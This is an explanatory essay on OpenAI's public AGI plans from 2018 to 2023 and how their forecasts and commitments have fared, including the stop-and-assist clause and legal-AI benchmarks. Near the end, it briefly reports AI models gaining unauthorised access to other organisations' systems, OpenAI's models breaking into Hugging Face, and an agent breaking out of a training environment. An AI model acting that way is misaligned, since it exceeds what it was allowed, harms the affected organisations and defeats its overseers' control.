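# OpenAI's public AGI plans, 2018 to 2023: what its leaders expected, and when

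## OpenAI before ChatGPT, and how a company's plan can serve as evidence

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity. Between 2018 and 2023, the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, published four texts on how they expected AGI to arrive and what they planned to do about it. OpenAI issued its Charter, a one-page statement of principles, in April 2018. Altman (2021) published the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* on a personal website in March 2021. After ChatGPT had made the company famous, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023 and *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) in May. Some of the claims in these texts include dates, the earliest of which,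 March 2026, has passed.

OpenAI's Charter described AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while in 2023 the company described it as "generally smarter than humans". In 2023, it used "superintelligence" to mean future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. In a presentation on the US Department of Energy's website, OpenAI (2023) described how a model like GPT-4 is made. The model first learns to predict, reason and solve problems from a large amount of data, which takes a great deal of compute. Developers then align it with human values and preferences, partly by training it on people's judgements of its answers.

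### From a non-profit laboratory to ChatGPT

OpenAI began as a non-profit research laboratory. OpenAI (2015) announced the laboratory on 11 December 2015, with Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as co-chairs, the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, as chief technology officer. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. They wanted their researchers to publish and meant to share any patents with the world. They gave no date for human-level AI, writing that AI had surprised people so often that it was "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach". The filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, kept the founding language about research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". AGI soon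 became central to how OpenAI described itself. On a mission page from before the Charter, when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI gave its purpose as building safe AGI and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible.

The need for computing power put pressure on OpenAI's non-profit structure. In a chronology published during a lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Work on a program to play the video game Dota had needed far more than the team first imagined. By OpenAI's account, the founders and Musk agreed that summer to create a for-profit as the next step, then fell out over who would control it, and Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. This account comes from one side of the lawsuit, though OpenAI published emails alongside it. OpenAI released its Charter two months after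 Musk left, while it was still a non-profit, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) noted on 10 April that the company had no current timeline for AGI.

The following February, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a language model trained simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would hold back the full model for fear of misuse and release a much smaller one.

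A month later, on 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit's board. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times the sum they invested, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. (The arrangement lasted until a restructuring in 2025.) OpenAI then had around 100 employees and no commercial products, and it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. The founders still declined to guess when that might be. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a joint post published the same day, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that recent progress made it reasonable to take AGI seriously, "though it's hard to know how far away it is".

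GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and Altman's essay came out the next March. The general public got to know the technology when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, between the two later texts.

When ChatGPT was released, OpenAI's leaders had already seen more than the public had. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that the model underneath ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022. The GPT-4 announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted the day it came out, mentions six months of work on aligning GPT-4, so OpenAI had that model in some form by the autumn of 2022. When OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond", 18 days before the announcement, its leaders had spent months with a stronger system than the GPT-3.5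 model on which ChatGPT had launched, and they knew more about the state of the technology than most of their readers did.

### The four texts side by side

The audience column below is inferred from what each text discusses, since none of them specifies its intended readers. The exact date of "Planning for AGI and beyond", 24 February 2023, comes from TechTalks' *OpenAI's AGI strategy* (2023), a commentary published on Monday 27 February that dates it to the previous Friday.

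| Text | Date | Author | Length | Apparent audience | Relative to 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | April 2018 | OpenAI, with no individual signatory | about 415 words | Staff, other AI laboratories, policy institutions | Before, by more than four and a half years |
| "Moore's Law for Everything" | 16 March 2021 | Sam Altman | about 2,900 words | American voters and policymakers | Before, by 20 months |
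| "Planning for AGI and beyond" | 24 February 2023 | Sam Altman, writing as "we" for OpenAI | about 1,500 words without footnotes | The general public, users, other AGI developers | After, by 12 weeks |
| "Governance of superintelligence" | 22 May 2023 | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever | about 800 words | Governments and rival developers | After, by nearly six months |

### Forecasts, commitments, hopes and hedges

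A company's plan contains several kinds of statement, which provide different evidence about what its leaders expect. A forecast is a statement that something will or may happen, which events can support or refute. Altman made one in 2021: "In the next five years, computer programs that can think will read legal documents". A commitment concerns the company's own conduct, as in the Charter's "We are committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe". Some commitments apply only under a stated condition. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A hope expresses a wish without committing the company or predicting an outcome, as when OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "we hope for a global conversation about three key questions". A hedge makes the statements around it somewhat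 less confident. Near the top of the same 2023 text, OpenAI acknowledged that "our current progress could hit a wall".

The verb alone is a poor guide to whether a statement is a plan or a forecast. index.vn's April 2026 article *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* groups "we will", "we commit" and "we expect" together as the language in which OpenAI set itself safety goals. But in the Charter, "we expect" introduces a forecast that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less of its research. Ten months after the Charter appeared, the company quoted that sentence when it held back GPT-2. Because OpenAI itself decides what it publishes, the fact that the forecast came true shows that the company acted in line with its own plan, but is little evidence of its skill at foreseeing events outside its control.

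Outside readers also tend to describe OpenAI's commitments as firmer than they are. ETO AGORA, an annotated collection of AI laws and policies, summarises one Charter passage as establishing that OpenAI "is committed to leading in technical AI capabilities". In the passage itself, OpenAI says it believes it must be at the cutting edge and promises to "strive to lead" in certain areas, a promise it could keep even if it failed to lead.

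### What a date adds, and what a cost adds

Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2130 can both say that AGI will come, and nothing that happens in the meantime will prove either of them wrong. Only the first can say that it will come by 2035. We therefore learn more about what a forecaster expects from a forecast with a date, and later readers can check whether it was right. Altman's 2021 essay makes forecasts over five years, which ended in March 2026, and over ten years, which end in March 2031. It also predicts that machines will do almost everything in the "decades" after that, but it doesn't say how many decades, so that forecast can't be tested in practice.

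To score a forecast, however, we need to know what would count as the event as well as when it is due. A program might "read" a legal document well enough to find a clause or well enough to replace a lawyer. Altman gave a deadline but did not specify which he meant.

Commitments reveal belief only indirectly, so they need a different test, which is how much the company would give up by keeping them. In the Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race. Any company could write that without giving anything up, whatever it believed, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the 2023 plan to a fine statement on climate change from ExxonMobil. The terms of OpenAI LP are harder to dismiss, because people do not usually agree to risk their own money just to make a company look good.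 Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

Even so, the profit cap is weaker evidence than it looks. A cap of 100 times the original stake costs nothing to an investor who expects to make 20 times, and it matters only if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable. OpenAI's leaders wrote rules for that outcome, which suggests that they took it seriously, and they said that if they succeeded, they expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff. But the cap was a sacrifice only compared with an ordinary start-up. It was looser than the terms of the 2015 non-profit, whose backers were donors, and OpenAI said it made the change because it needed to raise capital. The cap is also much weaker evidence if OpenAI could renegotiate it later.

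The expected cost of a conditional commitment depends on how likely the condition is to be met. Suppose that stopping work in favour of a rival would cost a company $10 billion. If its leaders see a 1% chance of having to stop, the promise has an expected cost of $100 million. At a 30% chance, the expected cost is $3 billion. The promise is therefore a serious undertaking only if the leaders doubt that they will come first, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they did.

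### Why "conceivable" is not a median

"Governance of superintelligence" says "it's conceivable that within the next ten years" AI systems will exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. "Conceivable" commits the signatories only to a probability that is above zero and large enough to be worth mentioning. A median forecast would give the date by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened. The statement makes no such claim, so it doesn't show that OpenAI expected superhuman AI by 2033.

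Suppose Ana and Ben both read that sentence in May 2023. Ana gives the event a 10% chance of happening by May 2033, and Ben gives it 60%. Both can agree with the sentence, because even a 10% chance makes the event conceivable, though Ben might have preferred a stronger word. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each gives the event a constant yearly chance, *h*, until it happens. That chance is about 1% for Ana and nearly 9% for Ben. The probability that the event has happened after *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the median is the point at which this probability reaches one half. Ben's median comes after about seven and a half years, at the end of 2030, and Ana's comes after about 66 years, in 2089.

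The same phrase therefore covers two people whose central expectations are nearly six decades apart, and later events won't show which of them wrote it. If the systems arrive by 2033, the result will favor Ben's forecast by six to one (60% against 10%), and if they don't, it will favor Ana's by a little over two to one (90% against 40%), but the sentence they both signed is consistent with either outcome. The surrounding policy advice doesn't distinguish them either, because even a 10% chance of a technology that might threaten human existence is reason enough to want an international inspectorate.

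Stronger wording does rule out more of the beliefs a speaker might hold. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, an anniversary post of December 2025, Altman wrote that in ten more years "we are almost certain to build superintelligence". Ana could not honestly say that, and neither could Ben, given his 2023 numbers. Whatever Altman privately thought in May 2023, the public claim was much bolder two and a half years later.

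### Who is speaking

The gap between Ana and Ben matters even more because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all signed "Governance of superintelligence", and wording that all three could accept may not be what any one of them would have written alone. The same goes for the Charter, which OpenAI said it had refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. Altman wrote "Planning for AGI and beyond", but it uses "we" for the company throughout and sets out the company's policy.

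Altman wrote "Moore's Law for Everything" in the first person and under his name alone, and it does not commit anyone else at OpenAI to its views. At the end he thanks 33 people, including Sutskever, for reading drafts, but that does not mean they endorsed it. At a seminar in early 2022, which the research group GovAI published as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman told the audience to take the essay's technological predictions seriously, as possibly better than average, but called its economic and policy predictions "probably bad". Asked at the same event when AGI would come, he said he was not sure of a timeline.

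## The OpenAI Charter of April 2018

OpenAI's Charter has a short preamble and four headings: "Broadly distributed benefits", "Long-term safety", "Technical leadership" and "Cooperative orientation". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) compared the page with an archived copy and found no change since at least 11 March 2019, the day OpenAI announced its capped-profit company. The Charter now online is therefore the same one that the company's investors agreed to put ahead of their own returns.

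### OpenAI's definition of AGI

The mission in the preamble is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI wrote that it would try to build safe AGI directly but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. Greg Brockman has made the same point more bluntly, saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of an advocacy campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure.

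OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that works well only while a person directs it step by step. A program that drafts a contract at a lawyer's request would not count, however good the draft, but one that took over the client's whole case might. Because "systems" is plural, several specialised programs could qualify together even if none could do everything alone.

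The rest of the definition is harder to apply. OpenAI did not specify which humans the systems must outperform, such as the average bookkeeper or the best one, or how to measure "most". If desk work accounted for 40% of the hours worked in an economy and 60% of the wages, systems that outperformed people at every desk job but no manual job would meet the definition measured by wages but not by hours. Economically valuable work also includes nursing and bricklaying, so on some counts AGI would need very good robots. OpenAI could have meant the work of 2018 or the work of whatever year AGI arrives. The two would differ because when machines do a task cheaply, people pay less for it, and work that machines still do badly becomes a growing share of what the economy values.

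Still, the definition concerns performance, which people can at least try to measure, and leaves aside whether a machine understands anything or is conscious. It is also stricter than the sense of AGI that many people use. A system that could do most intellectual work about as well as people do would be AGI in that looser sense, but would not meet the Charter's definition.

The Charter's definition of AGI was too loose for a commercial contract. For years, Microsoft was due to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a test. Willison cites reporting by The Information on a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This threshold is very different from the Charter's, because OpenAI could earn $100 billion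 from systems that help people with their work without outperforming them, while systems that outperformed people at nearly everything might earn less if competition drove down the price. In October 2025 the two companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. On 27 April 2026 they announced payment terms "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

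In the preamble's only sentence about timing, OpenAI wrote that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain" but that the Charter would guide it throughout AGI's development. The sentence contains no date, but the phrase "the timeline" suggests that OpenAI expected AGI to arrive eventually.

### What the four headings take for granted

Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The promise makes sense only if whoever controls AGI will have a large say in who benefits from it and might use that say to take too much power. The phrase "any influence we obtain" is fairly modest, because it allows for the possibility that OpenAI will have none.

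Under the same heading, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty (the duty of a trustee to act in someone else's interest) was to humanity. It anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources", and said it would always act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. This suggests that OpenAI's leaders expected to need a lot of money and saw that the people who supplied it might want something other than broad benefit.

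The "Long-term safety" section begins with a commitment to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to get other developers to adopt it. OpenAI therefore assumed that AGI would not be safe without deliberate work, and that one careful laboratory would not be enough. The stop-and-assist clause follows in the same section.

Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". On this view, only those who can build AGI will have influence over it, and governments and rivals would ignore the advice of a laboratory that had fallen behind. This is in tension with the previous heading, because by staying at the front OpenAI adds a competitor to the race it fears. People worried about alignment have raised that objection for years, arguing that safety researchers need time before AGI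 more than anything else, and that each impressive release shortens that time by showing other laboratories what works. To defend the Charter's position, OpenAI has to hold that having a safety-minded competitor at the front justifies some acceleration. That defence depends on how much acceleration, which OpenAI did not estimate.

The heading also contains a forecast that AI would have "broad societal impact before AGI". This could have proved wrong, since in 2018 one could still imagine AGI emerging from a laboratory into a world that earlier AI had barely touched. The forecast has held up well. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes an economy that is beginning to reshape around AI, while a personal AGI for everyone on Earth remains a goal.

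"Cooperative orientation" is the least demanding of the four principles. OpenAI promised to cooperate with research and policy institutions and said it was trying to create a global community to address "AGI's global challenges". It evidently expected AGI to cause problems that no one company or country could handle alone. OpenAI also predicted in this section that it would publish less of its research.

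### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI introduced the clause by warning that the last stage of AGI development could turn into a race that left developers too little time for safety. This worry is familiar in the study of arms races. Two laboratories close to AGI each gain by finishing first, and each knows that a rival may win by skipping time-consuming safety tests. Both may then cut their tests, even if both would prefer a slower and safer finish. If one withdraws and lends its people and computers to the other, the remaining laboratory has no rival to beat and has time to be careful. The remedy works less well with three laboratories, because the leader still has to worry about the one that did not withdraw.

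The clause applies if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would then stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", but wrote that a typical trigger "might be" a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival laboratory Anthropic, had a part in the clause.

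No one can measure a laboratory's chance of building AGI in two years, so the outcome depends on who makes the estimate, and OpenAI did not specify who that would be. If OpenAI were the judge, it would have a strong incentive to put a rival's chances at 45% rather than 55%. It would also have poor information, because the best evidence of a laboratory's progress is usually inside that laboratory. A rival could exaggerate its progress to get OpenAI to stop competing, or hide it to avoid attention.

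"Value-aligned" is just as open to interpretation. It might mean that the other project shares OpenAI's aim of benefiting all of humanity, that its leaders hold broadly similar political values, or that its technical work on alignment is sound. A state laboratory in an authoritarian country could be scrupulous about safety and still fail on political values. A commercial laboratory might have acceptable political values but not share OpenAI's aim, if it intended to keep most of the gains for its shareholders. "Safety-conscious" is a little easier to judge, since outsiders can look at a project's tests and its record, but OpenAI set no minimum standard.

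We don't know what stopping would involve either. OpenAI had no products in 2018, so "competing" could only have meant research. Stopping now might mean halting the training of new models while continuing to sell the old ones, or it might mean giving up ChatGPT. Assistance could range from sharing safety research to handing over staff and data centres. The other project would have to accept the help, and competition authorities might well object to an agreement between two of the largest companies in a market.

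The clause shows that OpenAI's leaders could imagine a stage when several projects were close to AGI and OpenAI was not in front. It gives no date for that stage, since the two years in its example could begin in any year. OpenAI kept competing after April 2018, so its leaders presumably thought that no suitable project had a better-than-even chance of success by April 2020, but hardly anyone at the time would have disagreed. The example reveals more about how they expected AGI to arrive, because a trigger of this kind is useful only if people can see AGI coming a couple of years ahead and competitors can see that another project is in the lead.

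### Two forecasts that events have tested

OpenAI's forecast that it would need substantial resources came true within 15 months. It created the capped-profit company in March 2019 to raise capital, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion, as much as all the founding donors had pledged in 2015. Announcing the partnership in a passage that Willison reproduces, OpenAI said its technologies required "a lot of capital for computational power". It planned to cover the cost by licensing some of them rather than building a product, which would mean "changing our focus".

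The forecast that OpenAI would need "substantial" resources was easy to make, given what its leaders had concluded in 2017 about the cost of computing power. It shows that they expected AGI to depend on money and computing power as well as ideas, which many researchers in 2018 would have disputed. But "substantial" could mean almost any sum, and OpenAI's preference for licensing over products did not last.

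The conflicts of interest that OpenAI foresaw have also arisen. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the non-profit the right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that this gives the non-profit, whose job is to put the mission first, a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

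OpenAI expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing, and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. Brockman had already written in January 2016, a month after the founding, that the best outcome might sometimes come at the expense of openness. OpenAI first acted on the forecast in February 2019, when it held back the full GPT-2.

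GPT-4 is the clearer test of the Charter's forecast. OpenAI had disclosed how many parameters GPT-2 and GPT-3 had. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a long technical report that left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of competition and the safety implications of large models. The forecast was therefore right that OpenAI would publish less, but only partly right about the reasons. Nothing in the Charter suggests that OpenAI would keep its methods secret from competitors, although the clause a few lines earlier is about a competitive race.

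The safety reason also looks somewhat weaker now. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though he credited it with leading OpenAI to the strategy of releasing its systems step by step. If he is right, the first big reduction in publishing was based on a mistake. As for the other half of the forecast, OpenAI did release an account of GPT-4's risks alongside the technical report. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came close to the "standards research" of 2018 when he published the company's scores on a measure that he proposed as a basis for shared limits on AI.

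### Reception in 2018

Early coverage focused on the ambition to build AGI at all. The Next Web reported on 10 April 2018 that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people, and said AGI was either the Holy Grail or Pandora's box, depending on whom one asked. It treated AGI and "sentient AI" as the same thing, though the Charter's definition gives no reason to. The article was friendly, expressing gratitude that OpenAI was a non-profit that did not have to please shareholders and taking the Charter as a sign that OpenAI meant to avoid an arms race.

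The Next Web paraphrased the stop-and-assist clause in a single sentence, saying that OpenAI would back off and discontinue its research if another company seemed to be on the verge of AGI. This made the promise sound simpler and more drastic than it was, because it left out the requirement that the other project be value-aligned and safety-conscious, and said OpenAI would give up research instead of helping a rival.

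Ilya Sutskever told the same outlet that norms for building a strong technical laboratory were well established, but that there was little precedent for an organisation meant to make AI's long-term impact go well. OpenAI had therefore worked with other institutions so that the principles "felt right not just to us". OpenAI also spoke of a "next phase" with more spending on people and equipment, which fits the Charter's forecast about resources. At least one commenter who followed AI safety found the Charter encouraging but didn't feel able to judge whether OpenAI would stick to it.

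### From the restructuring to "Our principles"

Until 2025, the binding operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm referred to the Charter. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes the agreement. OpenAI did not mention the Charter when it proposed in December 2024 to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could object to the change, got the Charter included again. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the new company "will publish" the Charter, described there as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain called this an important concession and quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who considered it a key one. Not For Private Gain said the company had to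 "adopt" the Charter and had therefore recommitted itself to stop and assist. California's wording supports that reading less strongly, since a company can publish a promise without being ready to keep it. Not For Private Gain also acknowledged that the clause would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. The California agreement requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change in the company's mission, but not before a change to the Charter.

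OpenAI was also changing other statements of its purpose at the time. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The mission sentence in the Charter never contained that word, though the Charter has a section headed "Long-term safety".

On 26 April 2026 Altman published "Our principles", with five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. AGI is less prominent in it than in the Charter. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found the text more personal, more political and more concerned with the present than the Charter. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* read it as a rationale for OpenAI's business decisions. There is some basis for that reading, since Altman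 defends buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" under universal prosperity. He contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power themselves. The Decoder pointed out that he does not consider a third possibility, a market of many competing providers.

Altman's 2026 statement omits the stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI had committed itself in 2018 to stop competing with another project and assist it. In discussing resilience, he wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods in which it would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that they had "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further with our work". The newer statement is a forecast ("we expect") and gives no example of what would trigger such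 a period. OpenAI could comply with it without ever giving up its own attempt to build AGI.

However, the 2026 passage goes further than the Charter by covering a dangerous situation in which OpenAI is ahead and by involving governments. The 2018 clause leaves out governments and applies only if a suitable rival gets close to AGI first.

Altman promised in the same text that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles changed, but he did not mention the Charter or explain why the clause was missing. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, and its website still carried the clause in June 2026. The company therefore had two public sets of principles, only one of which included the clause. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm whether it was still committed to stop and assist, and to describe what it had done to prepare, in the first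 annual public report required by the California agreement.

### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

Some readers think the Charter's condition has now been met. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises a blog post that applies the Charter's example literally. Altman's predictions for AGI had moved to roughly two years away, the window in the example, and public rankings of AI models placed OpenAI's GPT models behind those of Anthropic and Google. The post argues that if AGI is two years away and others are ahead, OpenAI meets its own condition and ought to stop competing. The post's larger point is about how founding ideals fare against economic incentives, and that point doesn't depend on OpenAI complying.

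OpenAI's other forecasts lend the first premise some support. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company said AI might be doing a significant share of its research by March 2028. That would fall short of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but it could speed up the development of AI that does.

The second premise is weaker. Rankings compare only public models, and laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. *Not For Private Gain* reported that OpenAI had judged its unreleased model Astra to have critical capabilities in cyber operations, the highest category in its safety framework. A small lead on a leaderboard is also poor evidence of who will reach AGI first, because the order can change with each release.

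There is also a gap in the logic, because "AGI in about two years" is a forecast about the world, while the Charter's example concerns one project's chances. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and three laboratories are equally likely to be first. Each then has a 20% chance of being first, well below even. If "success" means building AGI at all, whether first or not, all three laboratories, including OpenAI, might have a chance above 50%, and it would be unclear who should assist whom.

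This difficulty affects the clause as much as the argument. If success means being first, a rival can have a better than 50% chance of success only when it is well ahead of everyone else, which is when it has the least need to cut corners. OpenAI wrote the clause to prevent close races, where the pressure to skip safety tests is greatest, but in such a race no rival may ever qualify.

A defender of OpenAI could also doubt that either rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. Not For Private Gain noted that Anthropic's models, like Meta's, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But this defence would be awkward for OpenAI, because its own models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which the group considered arguably the most serious incident of this kind. And if neither Anthropic nor Google were careful enough to qualify, it would be hard to name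 a leading project that was, and the promise would apply to no one. The simplest defence is that OpenAI offered the two-year trigger as an example and left the real terms to agreements that it has never announced. That would answer the charge that OpenAI has broken its word, but it would also mean that the promise was never very definite.

My reading aside, the company's latest proposal deals with the race in another way.

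In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

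According to OpenAI, an agent had broken out of a training environment, and in September the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". In the Charter, OpenAI had accepted that it might fall behind and promised to help whoever was ahead. By late 2026 it was arguing for shared rules so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind. As Constantin pointed out, though, it did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to laboratories that broke the rules.

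## "Moore's Law for Everything" (March 2021): what AI would do, and by when

OpenAI's Charter called the timeline to AGI uncertain and gave no dates. Three years later, Altman gave several. He expected "computer programs that can think" to read legal documents and give medical advice by March 2026. By March 2031, they would do assembly-line work "and maybe even become companions". In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries. He also claimed, without giving a date, that smart machines would speed up the whole process by helping people make smarter ones. His longest forecast was that the next 100 years, to 2121, would bring far more technological progress than all the time since people first controlled fire.

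Altman hedged only the prediction about companions. He never used the term AGI in the essay, but a program that could do almost everything would meet most definitions of it. In a hostile 2022 reading, *Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train*, Karpf took AGI to be the essay's real subject.

Altman wrote that "we can imagine AI doctors that can diagnose health problems better than any human", which Karpf dismissed as "lazy sci-fi noodling". Altman was describing a possibility and gave no date, so the line should not be read as a forecast. The essay's dated forecast about medicine, that programs will give medical advice, is much more modest, since a program can do that and still be worse than a doctor.

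### A trend without a product

OpenAI had released GPT-3 less than a year before the essay came out. Altman mentioned neither GPT-3 nor language models, although reading legal documents and giving medical advice depend mostly on language. He wrote that existing AI systems were "still primitive, but the trendlines are clear", and did not claim that anything OpenAI had built was close to doing these jobs.

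Altman didn't say which trendlines he meant. To show that technology advances exponentially, he compared the present with the world 15, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 years earlier. Karpf objected that starting 15 years back conveniently included the arrival of the smartphone, and that digital life had changed much less in the ten years before 2021. The objection is fair, but a different trend mattered more to the forecast. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that language models get better at predicting text in a smooth, regular way as developers add parameters, data and compute. Anyone who trusted that result had a reason to expect much better language models by 2026, even if GPT-3 was unimpressive.

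GPT-3 was unimpressive at legal work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a 2024 keynote address, Surden showed an attempt from early 2022 to have GPT-3 write a motion for summary judgment, which asks a judge to decide a case without a trial. GPT-3 could not produce a coherent one. Surden, a law professor who had worked on AI and law for two decades, recalled that he and most researchers had thought models able to read documents and answer arbitrary questions were still many years off. Altman's five-year forecast, by then nearly a year old, was bolder than it looks now.

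On the loosest reading, though, the prediction had already come true when he made it. For about a decade, lawyers had been using software to sort through documents in large lawsuits, and websites had long offered to match symptoms to possible illnesses. Altman presumably meant to exclude such programs with the words "that can think", but he didn't explain what would count as thinking.

### Legal documents

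The test closest to Altman's wording appeared 13 months before his deadline. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested several legal products on reading tasks that junior lawyers do, such as answering questions about a document, summarising it or building a chronology from it. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reported that an assistant from the company Harvey answered 94.8% of the document questions correctly. The assistant beat the lawyers in four kinds of task and equalled them in the chronologies. Vendors could choose which tasks to enter, which probably made the results look better.

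In October 2025 Vals AI published a second test, on legal research, with 210 questions. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the lawyers were right 71% of the time and the AI products 80%. Ordinary ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised products, though it cited less authoritative sources. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, and the AI products took seconds or minutes. The lawyers did better on roughly a third of the question types, especially where they had to distinguish similar precedents or reconcile conflicting ones. The three largest legal research platforms did not take part, so the test may not have included the best products.

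Lawyers were also using these tools by the deadline. In the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), 62% of attorneys reported using AI, most often ChatGPT, up from 30% two years earlier. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reported a higher figure from a survey of more than 700 lawyers. Lawyers used AI mostly for research, but also a good deal for reading documents. In another 2026 survey, reported by Today's Wills and Probate, 62% of respondents used AI to summarise documents and 53% to review them. AI programs were plainly reading at least some legal documents by March 2026.

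Suppose instead that a program must do a lawyer's job to a professional standard with nobody checking. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark comes close to testing that. The model receives a client's files and must produce finished work, such as a report for the team handling an acquisition. Experts have listed the facts, conclusions and citations that the work must contain, and the model passes only if it includes them all. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported the first scores in May 2026, two months after Altman's deadline. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of the tasks.

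By 19 November the leader was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) recorded that it passed 27.1% of the tasks and satisfied 96.3% of the individual criteria. A model can satisfy nearly all the criteria and still make a mistake on most tasks. If it has a 96.3% chance of satisfying each criterion, and its mistakes are independent, it will satisfy all of 35 criteria only about 27% of the time (0.963³⁵). The improvement since May is partly due to a fairer test, because Harvey had by then removed 17 criteria that no model could have satisfied.

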